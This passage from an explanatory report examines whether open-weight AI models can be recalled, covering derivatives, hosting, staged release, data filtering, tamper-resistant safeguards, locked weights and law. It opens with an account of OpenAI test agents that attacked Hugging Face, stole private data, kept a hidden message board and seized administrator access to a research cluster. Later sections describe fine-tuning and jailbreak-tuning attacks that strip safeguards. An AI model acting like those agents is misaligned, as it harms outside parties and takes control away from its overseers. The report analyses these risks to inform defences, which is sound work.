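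| 4–8 July | Agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before it knew where the agents came from. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack had ended, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

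OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to trace the problem to its models. When the internal service failed in July, the security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route to greater access, and later rebuilt the service. The response also happened to erase the message board the agents had been using. But its leaders did not appreciate the significance of what another team had seen in May, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had repaired a server when the more important problem was how its models behaved, whereas with Claude in 2025, people could easily have blamed the model for faults in the servers.

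By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so for a time OpenAI shared control of those machines with the agents it needed to stop.

In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. Because nobody outside the company used the prototype, OpenAI did not need to replace it with an earlier version. The company also delayed some training of other models and tightened its controls, accepting that research would be slower.

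None of this could fully reverse the harm. The agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's private data, and Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its own systems. Cancelling a stolen credential prevents further use but does not recover data already taken. Some agents had also copied private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could take the dataset down, but neither company could delete any copy someone had already downloaded.

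## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately gives up control of every downloaded copy. OpenAI unintentionally lost the same control over the test data its agents put on Hugging Face.

When an update made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI returned them to the previous version in about a day. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two releases and point out that OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and their holders could still share them.

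A developer loses the ability to suspend a model for every user on the day it publishes the weights. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could have suspended the model for every user, as Anthropic had done with Claude Fable 5 the month before. After publishing the weights, it could suspend only its own service.

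### What people do with the file

Hugging Face is the main source of open weights, though other sites such as ModelScope also distribute them. Once someone has a copy, correcting the original usually doesn't fix that copy unless somebody updates it.

| What a holder does with the weights | What results | What a fix then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saves them | An identical copy | The holder downloads the new file |
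| Uploads them elsewhere (mirroring) | An identical copy at a new address | The uploader replaces the file, and everyone who downloaded it does the same |
| Compresses them (quantization) | A smaller, less exact copy | Someone compresses the new weights, and holders download the result |
| Fine-tunes them | A model with altered weights | Its maker repeats the training on the corrected weights |
| Merges them with another model | A model with two or more parents | Its maker repeats the merge |
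| Builds them into a product | An app whose users may not know which model it contains | The product's maker sends out an update |

Compression can let a model that once needed a server run on a laptop. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, reduces this to about 4 gigabytes.

Many people download a version of a model that someone else has compressed or converted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that organisations such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which repackage other developers' models, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If a developer corrected its model, these users would have to wait for the repackager to repackage the corrected version and then download the new file.

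Derivative models can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. People made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. The other 128 descend from two of the fine-tuned models.

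A correction to Granite would have to pass down this tree from one developer to the next. Suppose each developer had a 62.1% chance of rebuilding its model on the corrected one, the same as the average completion rate for the vehicle recalls described earlier. A model four steps down would have about a 15% chance of receiving the correction. The real chance is probably lower, because a hobbyist who uploaded a model two years ago has little reason to update it.

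A fault can also start partway down the tree. Casper and colleagues warn that a single contributor to a long chain of modifications can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden weakness planted on purpose). IBM's original would still be sound, but people further down would have to return to a version from before the fault.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Nobody knows how many copies of open models exist. Researchers mostly rely on download counts, which can be much too high or much too low. For example, an automatic test for vLLM, a program for running language models, keeps downloading a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses. But a company can also download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

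Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. To limit the effect of automatic downloads, they counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The 2,875 models that ranked in the weekly top 200 at least once accounted for nearly half of all downloads, so a fault in one of them could reach a very large number of users.

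Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. *The ATOM Report*, their paper, also gives a total of over 3 billion, but its regional figures add up to the lower number.

The most popular family in Lambert and Brand's data was Alibaba's Qwen, with 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in the previous six months, over three times what February's rate would produce. Downloads may have risen steeply, or the larger figure may include kinds of models that Lambert and Brand left out, such as image generators.

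Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary too.

| Who gave the figure | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (2026) | March 2026 | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, including every model tagged "Qwen" | March 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, as quoted by Rai | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |

Alibaba's figure is about twice the one Hugging Face gave that month, and Rai does not explain how Alibaba arrived at it. Even the lowest figure is far more models than Alibaba could track individually. According to the August report, people were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day.

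Counts of derivative models also depend on what the models' makers disclose. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, so they would miss an untagged derivative even if it had inherited the parent's flaw. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the main form of documentation on Hugging Face.

### A corrected file leaves the old one in place

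Uploading corrected weights changes only later downloads. A program that downloads the model by name each time it starts may get the new version, but a copy saved on someone's server stays the same. Unlike Microsoft Word, a file of weights contains no program that can check for updates.

The developer usually can't contact the people who hold copies either. Companies that recall child seats have the same difficulty. Some developers require people to share information about themselves before downloading, but among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail, those with this requirement made up only 1.2% of downloads in 2025. Even a complete list of people who downloaded the original would omit anyone who got it from a mirror or a repackager.

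Open-source software has had this problem for much longer. Drupal is a free program for running websites, and each site's owner installs a separate copy. Drupal's founder describes in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) how the project's security team handles a flaw. The team keeps the flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade, but it cannot install the upgrade for them.

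A developer of open weights could use the same procedure. It would help holders who act quickly, but attackers could also learn from it what to try on copies that haven't been updated. Website owners can often keep their own additions when they install a security fix. Someone who has fine-tuned a model may have to repeat the training on the corrected model and test it again, because fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the file.

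The correction might not survive that training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. If the developer had taught the model to refuse a certain request, a holder could undo this while training the model to write better invoices.

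A licence gives the developer little more control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes contrary to the original terms. If a developer changed its licence to forbid a faulty version, many of that version's derivatives would therefore be published under terms the developer had never agreed to.

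### An old model at new addresses

A developer can also delete its own page for the faulty model so that newcomers no longer find it there, but anyone with a saved copy can then create another page.

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, first appeared in 2022. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models on Hugging Face pages created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, and another, whose name ended in "archive", came fifth with 1.1%. Together they had a larger share than the top model, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Both pages almost certainly hosted new copies of the old weights, and the word "archive" suggests that someone wanted to preserve them.

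Mirrors can be popular even when nobody is trying to rescue a model. In the same researchers' ranking for all years, a page called "yolo-world-mirror" came third. Hugging Face could remove such pages, but it would have to find each one first, and it has no control over copies on ModelScope or a private hard drive.

### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Calling a release irreversible can mean that the developer cannot get every copy back, or that nobody can stop the harm once the weights are public. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

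Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. Hadley contrasts them with Fable 5, which Anthropic could withdraw because one operator controlled it. Buytaert strongly supports open weights but also calls a release "effectively irreversible", because the developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use them or ensure that safeguards stay in place.

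A recall of published model weights has to reach every copy, because any copy that survives can be used to make more. Suppose 1,000 people hold a model and each is independently 99.9% likely to delete it when asked. The chance that all of them delete it is about 37%. With 10,000 holders, it is about 1 in 22,000.

Withdrawing a model quickly would help only a little. gpt-oss-120b gets 3 million downloads a month, or about 4,000 an hour. Many of these are probably automatic or repeated, but an hour would still be long enough for somebody to save the file.

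Besides surviving copies, the second claim requires that people keep using them, that the companies hosting the model do not intervene, and that the remaining holders cannot or will not fix the fault. These further conditions hold for only some models and faults.

### Copies on a hosting company's servers

Many users of an open-weight model never have a copy of it and instead send requests to a hosting company or the developer's service. The operator can replace or remove the model for all its users at once. For these users, the model works much like one that its developer keeps private. Casper and colleagues accept that ending such a service can make a model much less accessible.

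Lambert and Brand obtained figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hosted models. The figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of the traffic. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released that December, had 27.2% by January 2026 but did not have a comparable number of downloads from Hugging Face.

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up over 600 gigabytes, so few people could run the model at home. If the main hosts removed a model of this size, most of its users would probably have to stop using it. Removing a small model would have less effect, because people can run it on ordinary computers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

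There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much open-weight use goes through hosts. OpenRouter cannot count requests to private copies, and a host that serves a million people may appear as one download in Hugging Face's figures. Longpre and colleagues also caution that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favour models people cannot get through an API elsewhere.

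Each host of an open-weight model also has to remove it separately. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud because Amazon offered it by agreement, but a company can host open weights without an agreement with the developer. If one host removed a faulty model, its customers could move to another that had kept it.

Hadley wants repositories and hosting companies to take on more responsibility, including checking customers who run models without safeguards at scale. He also describes how this could fail. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run on a home computer, but a company in a permissive country could remove the model's safeguards and offer it to anyone with an account.

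### Old models that people stop using

A faulty model also does less harm as people replace it with newer ones, even if nobody repairs it. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. But engagement on a website doesn't show how long a model stays in use, because a company that has built it into a product may keep running it for years without visiting its page.

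Meta's Llama models show how much the measures can differ. In OpenRouter's figures, their share of traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, where zero means that no Llama model was still among the ten most used. Yet in February 2026, Llama models were still the basis for 11% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked. Developers were still making new copies, with whatever flaws the originals had, after customers of one hosting service had largely stopped using the models.

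Download counts for old models can overstate this problem. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of the continuing demand for models from before 2023 to outdated software that loads them automatically and does nothing useful with them. Flaws in these copies do no harm while the copies go unused.

Most users switch to a new model because it is better, and leave the old one's faults behind without thinking about them. This turnover protects people less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who wants something that only the old model will do has a reason to keep it.

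### Repairs that holders can make themselves

Holders of open weights can do most of what the developer of an API-served model can do, but only for their own copies. They can install a corrected version or return to an earlier one they have saved, without waiting for the developer. They can also change the model's instructions or filter its answers.

Some repairs don't involve the model. In Buytaert's example, a coding agent's model writes a database command, but whether it runs depends on the permissions people have given the agent. If a model sometimes tried to delete customer records, a company could remove the agent's permission to delete anything, and the same weights would do much less damage. He argues that open weights distribute control among developers, repositories, product makers and users, and that each should answer for the decisions they control.

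This makes open weights easier to repair than the word "irreversible" suggests, but a holder first has to learn of the fault and have the time and skill to deal with it. A bank with its own engineers might install a correction within a day. A dentist using an appointment program may not know that it contains a language model, and depends on the program's maker to act.

External safeguards also work only while whoever holds the weights keeps them on. Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily switch off a filter supplied with the model. This hardly matters for a hospital that wants to avoid bad advice, since it has no reason to switch the filter off.

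### Faults that holders want to fix and abilities they want to keep

How well a response works therefore depends on what is wrong with the model. Suppose a million people use a model, 900,000 through hosts and 100,000 on their own machines. In one case, the model sometimes gives wrong drug doses, which nobody wants. In the other, it can help people break into computers, and 100 of its users want that help. In both cases, all the hosts withdraw the model, and 60% of the people with their own copies install a corrected version.

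| Users who still have the problem or the ability | Wrong drug doses | Help with break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone responds | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| After the hosts withdraw the model | 100,000 | Up to 100 |
| After willing holders correct their copies | 40,000 | Up to 100 |

The response protects 96% of the users from wrong doses. It might not stop any of the would-be intruders, since those who had relied on a host could download their own copies. Some might lack the hardware or skill to run a very large model, so withdrawing one could still stop many of them. The second case also has victims who are not counted in the table and never chose to use the model.

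There is good evidence that some people want models without safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that a simple search of Hugging Face found some 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned to remove them. The count doesn't show how many of those people intend harm, since a novelist may want a model that will write a murder scene and a security researcher may be tired of refusals. But Casper also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which has found that offenders prefer open models for making child sexual abuse images because they can work offline, with little chance of moderation or detection. Those offenders would not install a correction that stopped them.

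Other faults are harder to classify. Some people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran the servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, those people, including some the model harmed, could have kept using it.

How much it matters that a model cannot be recalled also depends on how dangerous its abilities are. Hadley cites a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, published four days before its weights. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. People who wanted help with hacking could therefore do better with those American systems, if they could get access and bypass the safeguards. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made mass-casualty harm much easier, but that he expected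 one eventually.

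## Keeping a means of repair when weights are released

Buytaert expects a dangerous open-weight model, and nobody could withdraw it once it was released. Before release, a developer can look for faults or train the model so that some never arise. It can also publish the weights in a locked form or, after release, try to reach the people who hold them. Only a lock would let the developer stop existing copies without their holders' help, and a locked model may no longer count as open.

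### Serving the model first and publishing it later

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release "one-directional", because a developer can publish private weights later but cannot make published weights private again. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Among other measures, they recommend staged release, in which the developer gives access to a few testers, then to the public through an API, and publishes the weights last. If a serious fault appears before the weights are published, the developer can still change or withdraw the model for everyone.

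Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way in August 2026. It said that security specialists it had vetted tried the model first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.AI introduced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. In Z.AI's tests, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit such flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version. Z.AI said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards, and it published the weights on 28 August.

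Two weeks is long enough to catch some faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI and its users noticed within three days. Other faults take longer. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Meta opened its Muse Spark 1.1 model to API customers on 9 July 2026 and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during a security test. If Meta had published the weights two weeks after the launch, they would have been public before anyone outside Meta heard of the problem.

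Rare faults are even harder to find. Suppose a fault appears in one request in a million and the API handles 100,000 requests a day. The fault has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once in two weeks, but somebody also has to recognise it.

A developer also learns little from an API stage about the altered versions that other people will make later. It can learn more by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer would usually leave such fine-tuning unrestricted at this stage so that it can see realistic misuse. The developer can also run its own attacks on the model. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing, fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other available models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*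 that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. This is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, which took such changes into account, but OpenAI reached that conclusion without outside oversight.

Developers do not stage every release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, when the model debuted. The company also previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, and planned to publish its weights after testing. Later that month, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* listed staged release as one of the company's safety measures. A developer that waits can lose customers if a competitor publishes first, so developers are probably strongly tempted to shorten the API stage.

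### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned how to make a virus more infectious has no such knowledge for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing such material from the training data would make a model harder to misuse. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.)

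The researchers wanted to remove from the training data biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents from the main phase of training passed this search. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. The milder version used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

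The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the removed subjects. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the removed subjects and about as well on unrelated ones.

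The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the subjects filtered out of their training data, in about 10,000 steps, each a slight adjustment to the weights. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

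A determined attacker could still train the model for longer. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the documents and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce. But only one attacker has to collect it, because that person could then publish the retrained model for others to download.

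An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less danger in this case, because a person who can search for the passage could also read it. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search better than novices, and that models that know a subject may likewise search better than models that don't. If so, filtering would still help. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

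The researchers report other limits to the experiment. The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. The questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. The researchers also could not rule out a more effective attack than the ones they tried.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. A model can learn to insult people from almost any large collection of human writing, while precise facts about a virus appear in relatively few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering would therefore probably not have prevented a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

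Hacking is a difficult case because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who have to fix them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies serving closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. An open-weight developer could adapt this by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the fully capable version on its own servers, where the developer could still withdraw it.

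In practice, developers' filters vary. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data but postponed filters for individual harms until future training. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering did not work when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nevertheless rates control of training data as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models. The institute's researchers helped to write *Deep Ignorance*, so this advice is informed but is not an independent check.

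Filtering also prevents a fault without providing a way to repair one. If researchers discover after release that the filter missed something important, the developer may have to train a new model from scratch and then persuade people to use it.

### Training safeguards to resist modification

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, with a little further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards harder to remove by rehearsing the attack. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

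1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove the safeguard.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less, while keeping the model's general ability.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of S(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, S is high when the attack has succeeded, and R is high when the model has lost useful abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ weight each part. The results depended heavily on the choice of S. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model hindered only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. Making the model's predictions about the dangerous material as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually hindered the whole simulated attack.

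In 2024 they reported that these safeguards could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, after tests with up to 26 kinds of attack. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies by other researchers in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and also made the model less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. They left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

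Newer methods have not solved the problem. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues found that the best defences confirmed by outside testers resisted several hundred training steps, although developers often claim far more. *TamperBench* (2026) describes nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences. Defences added during safety training were largely unsuccessful. The most damaging attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which combines further training with a trick prompt.

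The gap between the claims and the outside tests is understandable, because the designer of a defence can test it only against known attacks, while an attacker can keep changing the learning rate, the training text or the method until something works. Because the attacker has the weights, he can try as often as he likes without anyone noticing. Casper and colleagues conclude that such defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning too burdensome for many people.

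### Weights that need permission to run

A developer could keep more control by publishing the weights in encrypted form. To run the model, a holder would need a key, which the developer's server would issue after checking a licence. If keys expired every month, the developer could contain a fault by refusing to renew them. The key and the decrypted weights would have to stay inside secure hardware that the holder cannot inspect, because in ordinary software the holder could delete the expiry check or save the decrypted weights.

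Suppose a million copies have keys that last 30 days and expire on different dates. If the developer stopped renewing them, the average copy would run for another 15 days, for a total exposure of 360 million copy-hours. This is about a twentieth of the 7.6 billion calculated earlier for a defect that owners repair over 15 months.

This arrangement makes users depend on the vendor again, so a long outage of the licence server or the developer's bankruptcy could also stop copies without the defect from running. Longer-lasting keys would protect users from an outage but make a fault slower to contain. Any holder who extracted the decrypted weights could publish a copy that needed no key.

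Tse and colleagues consider such encryption promising but write that nobody has demonstrated it on a model as large as today's leading ones. Casper and colleagues expect that many smaller developers could not use it because it requires specialised secure hardware.

They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt questions for it, so nobody could use the model without the developer. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*.

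A developer could also publish most of the model and keep the rest on its own server. This is technically simpler but slower, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time and the two parts have to exchange data for each token. If every exchange took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens would take 25 seconds longer. Withholding a smaller part does not help much if attackers can reconstruct it, which Casper and colleagues say is easy for small hidden portions of small models. For large models, researchers do not yet know how much a developer would have to withhold.

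| How people get the model | Can a holder run it without the developer? | Can the developer stop existing copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary published weights | Yes | No |
| Ordinary weights for verified users only | Yes | No, but it knows whom to contact |
| Encrypted weights with expiring keys | Until the key expires | Yes, if the lock holds |
| Weights with a part missing | No | Yes, if nobody rebuilds the missing part |
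| API only | No | Yes |

If a model needs its developer's continuing permission, not just anyone can run and change it, even if the file is free. Casper and colleagues also say such releases are not open-weight in the traditional sense and treat them as a possible stage before full release.

Locked weights could still be useful. A hospital could run a locked model on its own machines and keep patients' records private, as long as the licence check did not transmit them. But researchers could not freely examine or change the weights. A lock would also remove the main benefit for people who value open weights because no company can take them away.

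### Hosts, notices and corrected versions

Once ordinary weights are public, a developer that finds a fault depends on other people, such as the hosting sites it asks to remove the model. The UK AI Security Institute thinks stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. It also suggests replacing the model with a safer one, so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner.

Software that compares model weights can help a hosting site find copies that people have uploaded again. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use weights alone to work out which models were derived from which, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can evade these methods with some effort, and the main obstacle is getting hosting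 sites to adopt them.

These tools might also help developers notify people. If a site's operators knew which models descended from a faulty one, they could put a warning on each model's page and alert its uploader. They could not reach someone who downloaded a model anonymously and never returned to the site.

A developer has a better chance of reaching large companies. IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires some companies with revenue above a set amount to undergo a security review by Z.AI if they offer the model as a service. If companies comply, Z.AI will know who some of the largest hosts are before anything goes wrong and can ask them to install a corrected version.

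The notice should identify the affected version and its known derivatives, explain how to test for the fault, and suggest a filter or another temporary measure for people who cannot update at once. If the fault is a dangerous ability, the developer might have to leave out details that would help attackers. Tse and colleagues warn that a correction works only if the people building on the model choose to adopt it. At best, the result is therefore like a vehicle recall with no reliable list of owners and no count of repairs.

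### Switches in the chips

Large models need powerful chips, so controlling the chips might offer another way to stop a dangerous model. Tse and colleagues mention one version, in which the graphics processor manages the key to an encrypted model and would not run the model without authorisation. This would help only if the developer had encrypted the weights before release.

Stopping a model that is already public in ordinary form would be much harder. The chip multiplies numbers, and there is no simple way to determine from them whether it is running a faulty model, a sound one or unrelated software. Anyone with a copy could also alter the weights slightly to evade a list of forbidden files. Governments could instead require chips that a central authority can switch off completely, but a shutdown would also stop everything else running on them.

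Any chips already in use without such a switch could keep running for years, and small models would still run on ordinary laptops. The switch would also have to resist both the chip's owner and outside attackers. Someone who stole control of it might disable hospitals' and banks' computers at the same time, much as an attacker might disable solar inverters through the platforms that manage them. Chip-level control is therefore more plausible for a few large data centres, which inspectors could also visit, than for every machine that can run a downloaded model.

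### What a legal order can reach

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping its supply, while a recall also covers products people already have. The provider of a model served through an API can comply fully, but the provider of an open-weight model can only change its own download page and service and warn the holders it knows about.

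The Commission might be able to reach some of these copies through other companies. Tse and colleagues explain that a company becomes a provider itself if it changes a model enough to alter its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The Commission could then address that company directly. But someone who merely runs a downloaded copy does not become a provider.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor once they are released, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models.

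California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. The duty covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control. A developer that had published its weights could therefore have complied by stopping the copies on its own machines, even if downloaded copies kept running. A duty to stop every copy would in effect have banned open release, because developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

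In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary programme to review the safety of powerful AI models. MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, writes that little is known about it but that it "apparently" excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which defended open models when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

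MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a mistake, but wants the government to review them and ban those that fail. To the objection that a review would be pointless because anyone can later remove the safeguards, he replies that people can also remove them from closed models, for example by fine-tuning. The comparison is weak because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse and close the account. A better reply is that reviewers could test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

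MacCarthy also argues that a ban could work after publication because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which US law can reach. A ban, like any removal by hosts, would affect very large models more than small ones. MacCarthy accepts that US law largely can't reach foreign hosts and proposes cooperation with other countries, particularly China, where many of the most widely used open models come from.

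## Whether central control or independent copies are safer

MacCarthy's proposed ban would keep the most dangerous models on servers that someone can switch off, because MacCarthy is mainly worried about a dangerous model that nobody can stop. Buytaert is mainly worried about a few companies controlling the models everyone uses, and would rather have organisations run models themselves than depend on those companies.

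### What each side claims

The argument for central control has three premises:

1. One party can see a fault, because every request passes through its servers.
2. That party can correct the fault for every user with one action.
3. No unrepaired copies remain afterwards.

Özcan and colleagues make this kind of argument about the most capable models. They would have developers publish the weights of such models only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced, but they do not want every model closed. They also point out that nobody systematically tracks dangerous abilities in advance, so a model may be public before anyone finds out that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

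The argument for independent copies has two premises:

1. No single error, attack, bankruptcy or government order stops everyone.
2. Holders can inspect a change, delay it or refuse it.

Buytaert defends this view in *Responsibility follows control* and reports that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter supporting open weights.

The two sides are closer than these lists suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that the company wanted to ban open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Buytaert would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. They disagree mostly about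 what to do without that evidence. Buytaert would publish by default, while Özcan and colleagues would wait.

### Fifteen hours of errors at ChatGPT

On the night of 9 June 2025, the servers that run OpenAI's models received an automatic daily update to their operating system. According to OpenAI, the update restarted a program that manages network connections, and that program then conflicted with another on the same servers. Many servers lost their network connections. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed.

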